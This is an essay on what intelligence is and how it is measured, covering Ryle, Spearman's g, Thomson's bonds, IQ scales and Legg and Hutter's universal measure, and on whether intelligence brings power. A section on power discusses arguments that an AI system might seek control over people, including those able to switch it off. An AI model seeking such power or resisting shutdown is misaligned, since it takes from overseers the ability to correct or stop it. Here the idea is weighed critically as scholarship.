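# Intelligence, its measurement and its relation to power

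## The two claims and what the words mean

Intelligence ordinarily means being good at learning, reasoning and solving problems. Psychologists have tested it in people for more than a century, biologists compare it across species, and computer scientists now score artificial intelligence (AI) systems on fixed sets of tasks called benchmarks. Power, in its broadest sense, is the ability to bring about what one wants. Many writers attribute humans' power over other animals to human intelligence, and some of them expect that machines more intelligent than people would prevail over people in the same way.

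That expectation rests on two claims. The first is that intelligence has a single scale, meaning that every mind, whether a person's, an ape's or a computer program's, could be ranked by one number. The second is that more intelligence leads to more power. Someone who accepts both would expect whoever ranks higher to win.

The claims are independent of each other. Height has a single scale, but tall people do not rule short ones. Armies differ in men, ships, guns and supplies, so military strength has no single scale, yet stronger armies usually beat weaker ones. Similarly, a psychologist could hold that test scores reflect one underlying quantity and that this quantity has little to do with who governs a country. A historian could deny that any such quantity exists and still think that groups with better memory, planning and language tend to prevail, but would then have to explain what "more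 intelligent" means without a single number to measure it. A person could also accept both claims or neither.

### Faculty or product of cognition

Part of the dispute over a single scale is about what "intelligence" refers to. It may refer to a faculty, a single inner capacity that causes every kind of intelligent performance. Or it may refer to a product of cognition, the combined result of many separate mental processes with no single capacity behind them.

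In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the best-known argument against assuming an inner cause. He attacked the doctrine that an act counts as intelligent because a private act of thinking came before it. On this view, a chess player runs over the rules and maxims in his head, then moves. Ryle had already attacked this doctrine in 1945, when he called it "the prevailing doctrine" about concepts of intelligence, as Kremer recounts in *Ryle's "Intellectualist Legend" in Historical Context*.

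Ryle's main objection is a regress. Thinking about a rule is itself something people do well or badly. A man about to rescue a swimmer might foolishly call to mind a cooking recipe. So if every intelligent act needs an intelligent act of thinking before it, that act of thinking needs another before it, and nobody could ever begin. Ryle concluded that what separates sensible from silly actions is "not their parentage but their procedure". A person who acts intelligently is doing one thing in a certain way, rather than first thinking and then acting.

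For Ryle, intelligence is a disposition, a readiness to act in certain ways when the occasion arises, as brittleness is the tendency of glass to shatter when struck. A clown who trips on purpose may make the same movements as a clumsy man, but the audience admires the clown's skill, which Ryle takes to be a disposition of this kind rather than a hidden second performance. Because intelligence shows itself in indefinitely many ways, unlike brittleness, which shows itself in only one, observers judge it from a range of evidence. When a soldier hits the bull's eye, they look at his next shots, his past record and the advice he gives his neighbour. They put a drunkard's one brilliant chess move down to luck once they see that most of his other moves break the rules.

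On this account, looking for intelligence as something separate from these abilities would be like the mistake of Ryle's visitor to Oxford, who sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the University is. The University is the way all of these are organised.

The regress argument counts against the doctrine that prior thinking is what makes an act intelligent, but it doesn't rule out every inner cause. Materials scientists can ask what in the structure of glass makes it brittle, and psychologists can likewise ask what in the brain makes some people quicker than others at a wide range of tasks. They might find one cause or many. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* records that many readers took Ryle to be defending behaviourism, roughly the view that talk about minds is talk about behaviour and dispositions to behave. A reader who rejects behaviourism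 can still accept the narrower point that having one noun is no evidence of one cause. The product view is therefore at least as natural a starting point as the faculty view, and choosing between them requires evidence.

### A word that both describes and praises

Intelligence is also hard to define strictly because calling someone intelligent both describes the person and expresses approval. Philosophers call words that do both "thick concepts", and "health" and "well-being" are standard examples. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that anyone who defines or measures a thick concept must decide which behaviour is worth counting, and that this decision brings in values as well as facts.

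Their examples are definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI by performance at "most economically valuable work", which gives little or no weight to unpaid work. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed a test in which a system must turn $100,000 into $1,000,000 within months. Steve Wozniak, a founder of Apple, proposed testing whether a machine can enter an unfamiliar American home and make coffee. A program could pass Suleyman and Bhaskar's test but fail Wozniak's because it has no hands, and no experiment could show which test is right.

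Values affect the measurement of intelligence through the choice of tasks and their weighting, which is the importance given to each task when several scores are combined into one. Once someone has made those choices, the scoring can be objective. Similarly, what people value partly determines whether good eyesight belongs to health, but it doesn't affect whether a patient can read the bottom line of an eye chart.

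One response is to treat a score only as shorthand for how somebody did on a particular group of tests. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this a deflationary reading. It also somewhat weakens the psychologist Edwin Boring's 1923 complaint that intelligence is "what the tests test". But a score read this way implies nothing about anything outside the tests, including power, so anyone who wants to connect scores to power needs separate evidence.

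### Patel's dilemma

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel describes the conversation that led him to the problem. He had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel conceded that he had more or less defined intelligence as power, and that by his definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

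He had offered a performance definition, in which intelligence is success in reaching goals across many environments. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter have stated one version of it mathematically. If intelligence is the ability to reach one's goals, and power is the ability to bring about what one wants, then more intelligence is more power by definition. The claim that "intelligence gives power" then needs no evidence, and no fact about dictators or physicists could count against it, because it contains no information about the world.

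The alternative is an ability definition, which identifies intelligence with particular mental abilities, such as abstract reasoning and learning, whether or not they bring success. Patel defines it as the ability to manipulate abstract concepts and rotate shapes. Under an ability definition, "intelligence gives power" is an empirical claim that may be false. Patel thinks the link is weak among the most powerful people. He points out that physicists do not run the world, and suspects that extreme power may correlate even less with this kind of intelligence than with height. He attributes power mainly to having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you.

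Both halves of the dilemma need qualification. A defender of the performance definition can reply that Stalin commanded an army and a police force, and that a fair comparison would give every competitor the same means at the start. If Stalin and a clever engineer were put ashore on an island, each with a knife and a box of matches, it is not obvious who would do better. The phrase "across many environments" already suggests this reply, since it excludes success that depends on one favourable position, just as a run of games shows that the drunkard's good move was luck. Under the revised definition, Stalin need not count as a genius, but there is also no guarantee that the intelligent hold power in the actual world, where people start with very different means.

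Patel's remark about physicists shows less than it may seem to, because an ability can contribute a good deal to power without the most powerful people having the most of it. Speed helps a footballer, for example, even though the fastest runners are not the best footballers. Working out how much an ability contributes requires data, including the test scores of people who hold high office.

The main danger is using both definitions in one argument. Suppose someone argues that intelligence gives power, that a certain AI system is far more intelligent than any person, and that it will therefore be far more powerful. The first step is certain only if intelligence means success in reaching goals. But people usually support the second step with high scores in mathematics and programming, which are particular abilities. The conclusion follows only if those abilities bring success in the world at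 large, which the argument has not shown.

### Power to act and power over others

"Power" is similarly ambiguous. Power to act is the ability to bring about effects one wants. Power over others is the ability to make other people comply or override their resistance. A surgeon has great power to act on a diseased heart but need not command anybody outside the operating theatre. A prison guard has a lot of power over the inmates during his shift but may have little power to arrange his own life.

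The philosopher Adam Bales applies this distinction to AI in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. He takes the idea of power over others from the political scientist Robert Dahl, who defined it, roughly, as getting people to do what they otherwise would not do. Such power does not always harm the people under it. A good basketball coach decides how the players train and who plays where, with their consent and for their benefit. Domination is the extreme form of power over others, and Bales distinguishes it by its illegitimacy. He also separates two other losses. People could lose the capacity to build a decent daily life, and humanity as a species could lose any influence over where civilisation goes. He concludes that the most radical kinds of human disempowerment would require AI systems to gain extremely strong forms of power, and he regards the case for expecting that as speculative.

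Much writing on AI risk begins with power to act. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes power-seeking as a tendency to keep options open and acquire resources, and says this does not mean wanting to dominate humans. An AI system that manages a company's supply chain would do both simply because they help with the task. The survey then turns to power over others, warning that a capable enough system might conclude that it should gain control over whatever could interfere with its objectives, including the people able to switch it off.

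An argument can get from one claim to the other, but it needs a further premise. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) observes that few versions of the argument for AI takeover include much discussion of what "power" means. He examines a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, in which the power of a situation is, roughly, how well an agent could expect to do from there, averaged over the different goals it might have. An agent that can still walk into a room with several exits has more power in this sense than one that has been shut down for good. Thorstad accepts that AI agents may well seek this kind of power, but objects that seeking it is compatible with almost any aim, including helping humanity, saving the whales or drinking green tea. He also argues that an agent won't necessarily do anything it takes to get something useful. He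 could use more money, he writes, but still would not rob a bank, because he cares about other things as well.

The premise is easier to defend where interests conflict. If people can stop an agent's plan, and the agent cares only about the plan, then power over those people is part of its power to carry the plan out. Whether the power to carry out a plan includes power over people therefore depends on what the agent wants and who can stop it. Greater intelligence, on either definition, does not determine either of these.

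### Comparing minds without a single scale

We still need to answer the historian's question of what "more intelligent" can mean without a single scale. Three imaginary minds can serve as an example. Each has an ability profile, which is a list of separate scores for abilities such as reasoning, memory and dealing with people.

| | Mind A | Mind B | Mind C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ability | 90 | 60 | 50 |
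| Second ability | 40 | 80 | 30 |
| Third ability | 60 | 55 | 50 |
| Total with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 74 | 63 | 46 |
| Total with weights 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 54 | 71 | 38 |

The total is the sum of each score multiplied by its weight. If the first ability has a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, A gets 0.6 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.2 × 60 = 74 and B gets 63. If the second ability has the 0.6 instead, A gets 54 and B gets 71. In general, A leads when 30 times the first weight plus 5 times the third exceeds 40 times the second. Equal weights put B ahead by 65 to about 63, but choosing equal weights is still a choice. Economists face the same problem when they add haircuts to steel, and they solve it by using market prices as weights. OpenAI's definition of AGI similarly relies on the market to determine which abilities matter.

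C scores below both A and B on all three abilities, so it ranks below them under any weights, provided none is negative. Mathematicians call an arrangement like this a partial ordering, meaning that some pairs have a definite order and others have none. Someone who rejects a single scale can therefore still say that A is more intelligent than C, and can ask whether A's advantage would bring it power.

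C's rank does depend on which abilities are on the list. If we add a fourth ability, at which C scores 70 and the others score 65, C comes first when that ability has enough weight. As the list grows, it becomes rarer for one mind to lead on every ability, so claims that one mind is superior outright are safest when the list contains only the abilities that matter to a particular contest.

Power raises the same problem. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) models an agent that chooses among branching courses of action, and asks which choices give it more power when nothing is known about its final goals. He proves that no notion of power useful for nearly any goal can rank all the agent's options. For instance, a large fortune may serve some goals better, and a seat in parliament others. Tarsney adds that power better predicts what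 an agent will do if the agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An option of that kind compares with ordinary ones roughly as A compares with C, because it would serve almost any goal better.

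## Spearman's general factor of human test scores

If people who were better at one kind of mental work were usually better at the others too, as with the imaginary minds A and C, the choice of weights would matter much less and one number might describe people fairly well. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported such a tendency among schoolchildren and concluded that a "General Intelligence" explained it.

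Spearman's evidence consisted of correlations, which are numbers between −1 and 1 that measure how closely two sets of scores go together. A correlation is 1 when the two sets match perfectly, 0 when high scores in one go with neither high nor low scores in the other, and negative when high scores in one go with low scores in the other.

### Spearman's schoolchildren

Spearman drew his fullest table from a preparatory school of 33 boys. He had a ranking of their musical ability and their examination places in classics, French, English and mathematics. He adjusted the examination places for age. "English" meant every lesson in the English language, including history and geography. He also used a monochord, an instrument with one string, to test how small a difference in pitch each boy could hear. Since practice sharpens the ear, he based the main pitch results on the 22 boys who took music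 lessons.

| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | – | 0.40 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | – |

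Every correlation in the table is positive. Oddly, musical ability correlated more strongly with classics (0.63) than with the ability to tell two tones apart (0.40). The correlations also form a regular pattern, which Spearman called a hierarchy. Classics correlates more strongly than French with each of the other four measures, French more strongly than English, and so on down the list, with two ties and one exception. Spearman's explanation was that all six measures depend on a common factor, classics most and music least.

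Unreliable tests make a correlation look weaker than it is, and Spearman devised a correction. He divided the observed correlation between two measures by the square root of the product of their reliabilities, a measure's reliability being its correlation with a repetition of itself. To check the formula, he had a man and a woman shoot repeatedly at the same series of numbered bands on a target. The man's hits correlated with the woman's at 0.52, his rounds correlated with each other at 0.74, and hers at 0.36. Dividing 0.52 by √(0.74 × 0.36) gives almost exactly 1, which is correct because both had aimed at the same bands.

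He then used the correction to estimate the correlation between what the four school subjects had in common and what the two musical measures had in common. One method gave 1.04 and another 0.96, and he averaged them to 1. No true correlation can exceed 1, so the 1.04 shows that an estimate from so few boys was rough.

Spearman inferred from results like these that dissimilar mental activities correlate only because all of them draw on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". The words in brackets left more room for rival accounts than his later reputation suggests. He also found a limit to the rule in two Latin exercises and two French ones, which shared most of their common element across the two languages, although each pair also shared something of its own. He wrote that the principle needed far more evidence before anyone could accept it as general.

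Critics of public examinations complained that good marks in Greek syntax did not show that a man could command troops or administer a province. Spearman hoped that examiners would first measure general intelligence accurately and then find out how much it mattered for a given post, compared with honesty, zeal or force of will. He therefore treated the link between intelligence and fitness for command as not yet established.

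### How one factor produces a table of correlations

The mathematics is easiest to follow with four imaginary tests. Every score is a distance from the average, counted in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely scores spread. In Spearman's model, each person's score on a test is then

score = loading × g + specific part

Here g, the general factor, is the person's standing on whatever the tests have in common. The loading is a number that expresses how far the test depends on g. The specific part belongs to that test alone, and has no correlation with g or with the specific part of any other test. Two tests can therefore correlate only through g, and their correlation is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 give this table:

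| | Test 2 (0.7) | Test 3 (0.6) | Test 4 (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 (0.8) | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Test 2 (0.7) | – | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Test 3 (0.6) | – | – | 0.30 |

Nobody can observe g directly, but the model has a consequence that anyone can check. Four tests form two pairs in three different ways, and for each way one can multiply the two correlations:

- 0.56 × 0.30 = 0.168
- 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.168
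- 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168

The products are equal because each is made up of the same four loadings (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.168). Spearman later used the differences between such products, called tetrad differences, as his test for a general factor. If a single factor explains the correlations, these differences should be zero apart from chance.

The loadings can also be worked out from the correlations. For Test 1, 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64, which is the square of its loading, 0.8. The squared loading is the share of a test's variance (the square of its standard deviation) that g accounts for. Here g accounts for 64, 49, 36 and 25 per cent of the variance in the four tests, or about 44 per cent on average.

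Real scores can fail the check. If Tests 1 and 2 were both vocabulary tests and correlated at 0.70 instead of 0.56, the first product would rise to 0.21 while the others stayed at 0.168, and one factor would no longer be enough to explain the correlations. The four school subjects in Spearman's table give products of 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47, which are close but not equal.

Spearman's theory, in which g was very nearly the only factor, failed more clearly on larger and more varied sets of tests. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2007), in *g, a Statistical Myth*, calls it "about as refuted as a statistical hypothesis gets". Psychologists kept g as the largest factor but added others for groups of similar tests, such as verbal or spatial ones. Methods that replace many correlated scores with a few calculated quantities of this kind are called factor analysis. John Carroll, for example, analysed the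 29 tests of the 1989 Woodcock-Johnson battery, a set of tests that people take together. According to *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, a reply to Shalizi by the pseudonymous blogger Dalliard, g accounted for 59 per cent of the variance that the tests shared, and nine narrower factors accounted for the other 41 per cent.

### Thomson's many small processes

From 1914 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued that a table like the one above could arise without a general faculty. He first made the argument using dice, then developed it into a model in which the mind contains many small processes, which he called bonds.

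Imagine 10,000 of them, all equally important and all independent, so that strength in one says nothing about strength in another. Each test draws on some of them at random, and a person's score is the sum of the strengths of those it draws on. Let the four tests use shares of 0.64, 0.49, 0.36 and 0.25. Test 1 then uses 6,400 processes and Test 2 uses 4,900. Since the draws are random, Test 2 should pick up about 49 per cent of the processes in Test 1, which is 3,136. The correlation between two such sums is the number of processes they share divided by the square root of the product of their sizes:

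3,136 ÷ √(6,400 × 4,900) = 3,136 ÷ 5,600 = 0.56

In general, the expected correlation between two tests is the square root of the product of their shares. The square roots of the shares are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, so all six correlations are the same as under Spearman's model, and the tetrad products are again 0.168. But only about 282 of the 10,000 processes take part in all four tests, and each of those counts no more than any other process.

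Shalizi simulated a version of this. He generated scores for 1,000 imaginary people on 11 tests that drew on 2,766 independent abilities, with no general ability among them. A standard factor analysis found one factor that described 48 per cent of the variance, and a statistical check found no sign that more were needed. The 48 per cent was high by chance, as the average over a thousand repetitions, also without a general ability, was 29 per cent.

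The result proves that correlations of this form do not establish a single cause, but it does not rule one out. *Measuring mental capacity* (Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary, 2013) calls Spearman's and Thomson's models "statistically indistinguishable", though they imply very different things about how the brain works. Shalizi compares factor analysis to a stopped watch, which may show the right time but is no evidence of it. He does not offer Thomson's model as a serious picture of thought, and he concedes that its general factor is too neat, since real test batteries need more than one factor.

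Tredoux (2025) points out in *A gaggle of g's* that Thomson's model needs a pool of processes that can each contribute to any test, although Thomson often wrote as if chance alone produced the pattern. Such a process is already a small piece of general ability, so Thomson has assumed what he set out to explain. The shares 0.64, 0.49, 0.36 and 0.25 are also just Spearman's squared loadings.

Tredoux is right that the model doesn't produce correlations from nothing. But changing one large cause would have a different effect from changing one of 10,000 small ones. A drug that strengthened Spearman's common function would raise every score, most of all on Test 1, while a drug that strengthened one of Thomson's processes would hardly affect any score. Researchers could therefore distinguish the two models by experiment, though not by correlations, if they could find a cause to change.

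In his notes *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), Shalizi suggested a way to distinguish Spearman's general factor from Thomson's processes using test scores alone. With random error removed, any one of a person's scores would determine the rest if a single factor produced them all, but not if Thomson's processes did. However, people may also have lasting abilities specific to one test, as Spearman supposed, and then one score would not determine the rest under his model either.

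Under Thomson's model, g could also provide a scale for comparing people even if it is a product of cognition rather than a cause of it. Adding up a person's strength over all 10,000 processes gives a single number, which could rank people quite well. Similarly, a household's wealth is a single figure that consists of a house, a car and some savings, but no additional thing called wealth causes the household to own them.

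### Mutualism and process overlap

Two more recent theories also do without a single cause, and both say more than Thomson did about where the correlations come from.

Han van der Maas and colleagues (2006) proposed that they arise as children develop. In their theory, mutualism, abilities start out unrelated, but growth in one helps the others to grow. For instance, a child with a large vocabulary can follow an explanation of arithmetic more easily. When growth stops, each ability stands at its own natural limit plus a contribution from the rest. If there are only two abilities, and each adds 0.3 of its level to the other, their final levels are

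x₁ = K₁ + 0.3x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + 0.3x₁

where K₁ and K₂ are the limits that each would have reached alone. Suppose that these limits vary equally from child to child and have no correlation with each other. The final levels still correlate at 2 × 0.3 ÷ (1 + 0.3²), or about 0.55. A psychologist who tested only adults would find a general factor that was not there at the start. In a later paper van der Maas's group called g "an index variable without a causal role", while allowing that some components of intelligence, such as working memory, may well have their own basis in the brain.

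Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway (2016) stay closer to Thomson. In their process overlap theory, every test draws on several processes. Some processes handle only words, numbers or shapes. Executive processes, such as holding information in mind and ignoring distractions, are used in a much wider range of tests. Test scores correlate mainly because the tests share these executive processes.

The theory adds that strength in one kind of process cannot make up for weakness in another. Suppose a puzzle requires a person to keep several facts in mind, which she manages half the time, and to understand the wording, which she manages nine times in ten. Her chance of solving it is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Perfect verbal skill would raise it only to 0.5. Weak executive processes can therefore lower someone's scores on many tests, which would explain why some studies find stronger correlations among people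 with lower scores. Kovacs and Conway reject the objection, which a defender of g might raise, that the executive processes are g under a new name, because there are several of them and none takes part in everything.

Studies that follow people over time offer some support for mutualism. Rogier Kievit and colleagues (2017) tested teenagers and young adults twice and found that those who reasoned better at the start gained more vocabulary, and those with larger vocabularies at the start improved more in reasoning. The result is not conclusive, because a single cause that matured at different speeds in different people could produce something similar.

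Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026) argue in *More than "just 1 g"?* that both sides are partly right. When psychologists group similar tests together, the factor for reasoning about unfamiliar problems is often impossible to tell apart from g. Yet the single tests with the highest loadings on g tend to be those that depend most on acquired knowledge, such as vocabulary. If g were the only route from genes to test scores, genes would have no separate effects on particular tests. Combining four large genetic studies, Sarraf and colleagues found such effects, and they were larger for knowledge tests. They infer that there are two general factors, a causal one behind reasoning and a weaker one that only sums up many influences on knowledge. The finding depends on how they sorted tests into the two groups, and two general factors are only one possible reading of it. The result justifies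 further study, but it gives little reason to abandon either view until other teams obtain the same pattern.

### The evidence for g

Whatever causes g, it is easy to find again, partly for a mathematical reason. When tests all correlate positively, totals with quite different weights rank people in much the same order. Suppose one examiner gives the four imaginary tests weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and another gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4. The two totals correlate at 0.90, compared with 0.67 if the tests had been unrelated. Weighting is therefore less of a problem for human test scores than the example of A and B suggested, although changing the weights can still reverse the order of two people.

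Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004), in *Just one g*, point out that some earlier studies of how stable g is did little more than illustrate this theorem. For a stricter check, they used data from 436 adults, mostly twins who had grown up apart and their relatives and spouses, who had completed three batteries with 42 tests in all. Different psychologists had designed the batteries, with different ideas about what mental ability consists of. Johnson and colleagues calculated a separate g from each battery, and the three correlated with one another at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. *Still just 1 g* (2008) reports consistent results from five batteries.

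In *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, Dalliard treats this as evidence against Thomson, arguing that batteries that sample different processes should yield different g's. That doesn't follow if each test samples processes at random. Under Thomson's model, any two tests then correlate at the square root of the product of the shares of processes they sample, whichever batteries they come from. All 42 tests would fit a single factor, and the g of one battery would correlate perfectly with the g of another. The result does count against a version of the model in which each battery draws on its own small set of mental processes.

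The correlations also appear outside the West. *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations* (Warne and Burningham, 2019) analysed existing data from countries that were neither Western nor industrialised. RIOT IQ's *Is Intelligence Just A Western Concept?* (2025), Warne's account on a test company's website, gives the totals as 97 samples and 50,103 people. The first analysis found a single factor in 71 samples. It found several factors in 23 others, and a second analysis of those factors gave one general factor. The Psychologist reports that the first factor explained almost half of the variance on average, much as in Western samples. Warne and Burningham add that the study cannot show whether one society has more ability than another, because nobody had checked that the tests worked the same way in each.

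The figure of almost half is less impressive than it sounds. As Shalizi explains, any set of positively correlated variables must have a leading factor on which all of them load positively. He generated random positive correlations among five imaginary variables a thousand times, and one factor described 47 per cent of the variance on average. The finding is informative because the correlations were positive in so many places, which no theorem guarantees.

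Shalizi suspects that psychologists create the positive correlations themselves, by accepting a new intelligence test only if it correlates with the old ones and then citing the correlations as evidence for g. Dalliard's best reply is a list of tests whose designers weren't trying to make them correlate. The designers of the 1989 Woodcock-Johnson battery regarded g as a statistical artefact, yet all its tests correlate positively, the weakest pair at 0.05 and the strongest at 0.73. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget devised tasks to study how all children develop and had no interest in ranking them. When 150 children did 27 such tasks, their scores showed a general factor with loadings from 0.32 to 0.80, though the sample included extra children with mild intellectual disabilities, which tends to raise correlations. These cases largely answer Shalizi's charge, but they don't affect Thomson's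 argument, because his model was meant to explain real correlations.

### Is g a thing, and is it intelligence?

In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould accused Spearman and his successors of reification, or treating an abstraction as a thing. He argued that factor analysis can describe the same correlations with a large general factor or, as the American psychologist Louis Thurstone preferred, with several separate abilities and no general factor. The mathematics provides no way to tell which is real.

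Science News' *Essence of g* recounts that Spearman thought of g as a kind of "mental energy", which gave Gould some grounds for the charge. But Thurstone's solution did not hold up well. The seven abilities he presented as independent in 1938 turned out to correlate, and he later accepted that a general factor might stand above them. Tredoux adds that if it is wrong to turn one factor into a thing, Thomson's thousands of bonds must be worse. Scientists also posit unseen causes with good reason, as chemists did with atoms long before anyone could produce an image of one. But chemists had several independent kinds of evidence for atoms, and Gould's charge holds against anyone who infers a faculty from correlations alone.

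Boring's remark that intelligence is "what the tests test" concerns the gap between g and the ordinary meaning of "intelligence". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interpret him as saying that psychologists had set aside most of what people mean by the word in favour of the part that tests could measure. Boring admitted that his definition was narrow, and offered it as a starting point that later research could widen. Defenders of g can accept that the definition is narrow. Warne and Burningham define g simply as the variance shared by a set of mental tests, and note that only some theorists equate it with general intelligence. By this definition g certainly exists, but it need not cover wisdom, judgement of character or skill in handling people.

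### What an IQ score is

Most people encounter g as an IQ, short for intelligence quotient. The name dates from when psychologists divided a child's "mental age" by the child's actual age. Publishers of modern tests instead give the test to a large sample of people, set the average for each age group at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, and score everyone else against that sample. Someone with an IQ of 115 did better than about 84 per cent of people of the same age, and someone with 130 better than about 98 per cent.

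An IQ is therefore a rank within a population, converted into a number. It depends on whom the publisher tested and when. The adults in the study by Johnson and colleagues had an average IQ of 118.5 by the standards of 1955. Average performance rose for decades afterward, so the same answers would have earned them lower scores by the standards of 2000.

"Twice as intelligent" has no meaning on the IQ scale. One person's IQ of 140 is twice another's 70 only because test publishers, by convention, set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15. If they had chosen 500 and 100, the same two people would score about 767 and 300, a ratio of more than two and a half. Similarly, 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68°F and 50°F. Counting correct answers doesn't help either, because adding easy questions can change the ratio between two people's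 totals.

A rank among people also gives no place to an ape or a computer program. The problem goes deeper than the lack of a suitable comparison group. Factor analysis works only on differences between the individuals in the sample. Nearly every adult can speak a language, so the bare capacity to learn one contributes almost nothing to g, even though it may be among the largest differences between people and apes. What makes one person better than another at mental tests may have little to do with what separates humans from other species. (Researchers can look for a general factor among AI systems too, but they would have to find it in those systems' own scores.)

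In a series of works from the 1990s, the Australian psychologist Joel Michell argued that psychologists never tested whether the attributes they claim to measure are quantities. Length is a quantity because lengths add up, as anyone can check by laying two one-metre rods end to end beside a two-metre rod. Other attributes have only an order. Diamond scratches quartz and quartz scratches chalk, but this gives no meaning to the claim that diamond exceeds quartz in hardness by as much as quartz exceeds chalk. Intelligence might be a quantity, or have only an order, or not even an order. According to Michell, this is an empirical question, and psychologists skipped it by defining measurement as any assignment of numbers according to a rule.

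Researchers can test indirectly whether reasoning ability is a quantity, even though they cannot lay two people's reasoning end to end as they could two rods. Mathematical psychologists showed in the 1960s that if performance depends on a person's ability and a problem's difficulty, and the two combine by addition, the order of results across many people and problems must follow certain patterns. Michell complains that testers rarely looked for these patterns. Some psychometricians reply that they do test whether ability is a quantity, because they fit models that assume it is and reject those that fit badly. Michell answers that a good fit does not show that ability is a quantity, because a model can fit well when the attribute has only an order.

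The dispute matters more for some uses of the scores than for others. A school that wants to admit the fifty highest-scoring applicants only needs to rank them. Someone who claims that the gap between an average person and Einstein is small compared with the gap between a mouse and a person also needs to know the size of each gap, which an IQ scale does not measure.

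## Legg and Hutter's universal measure of intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's mathematical version of the performance definition is the most serious attempt to measure intelligence on a single scale. Unlike IQ, it assigns a number to any mind, whatever its body, senses or species.

### From seventy definitions to one

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists 71 definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. The definitions differ a good deal. Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test, wrote of "a fundamental faculty", while Anne Anastasi called intelligence "a composite of several functions". Lewis Terman, who adapted Binet's test for Americans, defined intelligence as the ability to think abstractly, and Robert Sternberg as skill in achieving whatever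 one wants in life.

Legg and Hutter looked for what many definitions of intelligence had in common. They found that intelligence is usually described as a property of an individual dealing with an environment, is related to success in reaching some goal, and depends on how well the individual adapts to different goals and environments. They combined these features by defining intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", where an agent is anything that acts.

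This summary favours some of the 71 definitions over others. Terman's, for instance, mentions abstract thinking but no goal. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) reply that Terman only replaces the problem of defining intelligence with that of defining abstract thinking. They regard reasoning, planning and learning as capacities that help an agent reach its goals, and intelligence as the effect of those capacities. Other minds might achieve the same effect through capacities that humans lack. On this account, intelligence is a product of varied cognitive capacities but still has a single scale.

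### Agents, environments and rewards

Legg and Hutter turn the phrase into mathematics by describing every task as a game played in rounds. In one of their examples, somebody tosses two coins each round, and the player wins a dollar for correctly guessing how many will land heads. With fair coins, the best plan is always to guess one, which is right half the time, whereas two heads come up only a quarter of the time. But if each coin lands heads nine times in ten, two heads come up 81 per cent of the time, and a player who notices this should guess two instead.

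The player is the agent, and the coins and the payments make up the environment. In each round the agent chooses an action and receives an observation (how the coins fell) and a reward. Its only goal is to collect reward. This one goal can cover many different tasks because each environment has its own rule for what earns reward, just as a dog that wants only treats can learn many different tricks.

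Which agent scores higher can depend on how long they run. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round. Another explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the quick agent leads by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the explorer leads by about 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a time limit by admitting only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so each environment sets its own balance between early and late rewards.

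### The formula

The intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in the environment μ. The sign Σ means adding up the results for every computable environment, meaning every environment a computer program could simulate. These include games of chance, since a program can describe the odds without fixing the outcome.

K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. A string of a trillion zeros, for example, has low complexity, because a very short program can print it. A string of a trillion digits generated by coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string can reproduce it.

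The term 2^(−K(μ)) sets the weight of each environment. Each extra bit of program halves the weight, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit environment has about a millionth. The weights have to decline in some way, because there are infinitely many environments and equal weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to express Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. The usual answer to "2, 4, 6, 8, ?" is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, followed by 58.

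A complex environment is not necessarily difficult. For example, any agent succeeds in a complex environment that gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

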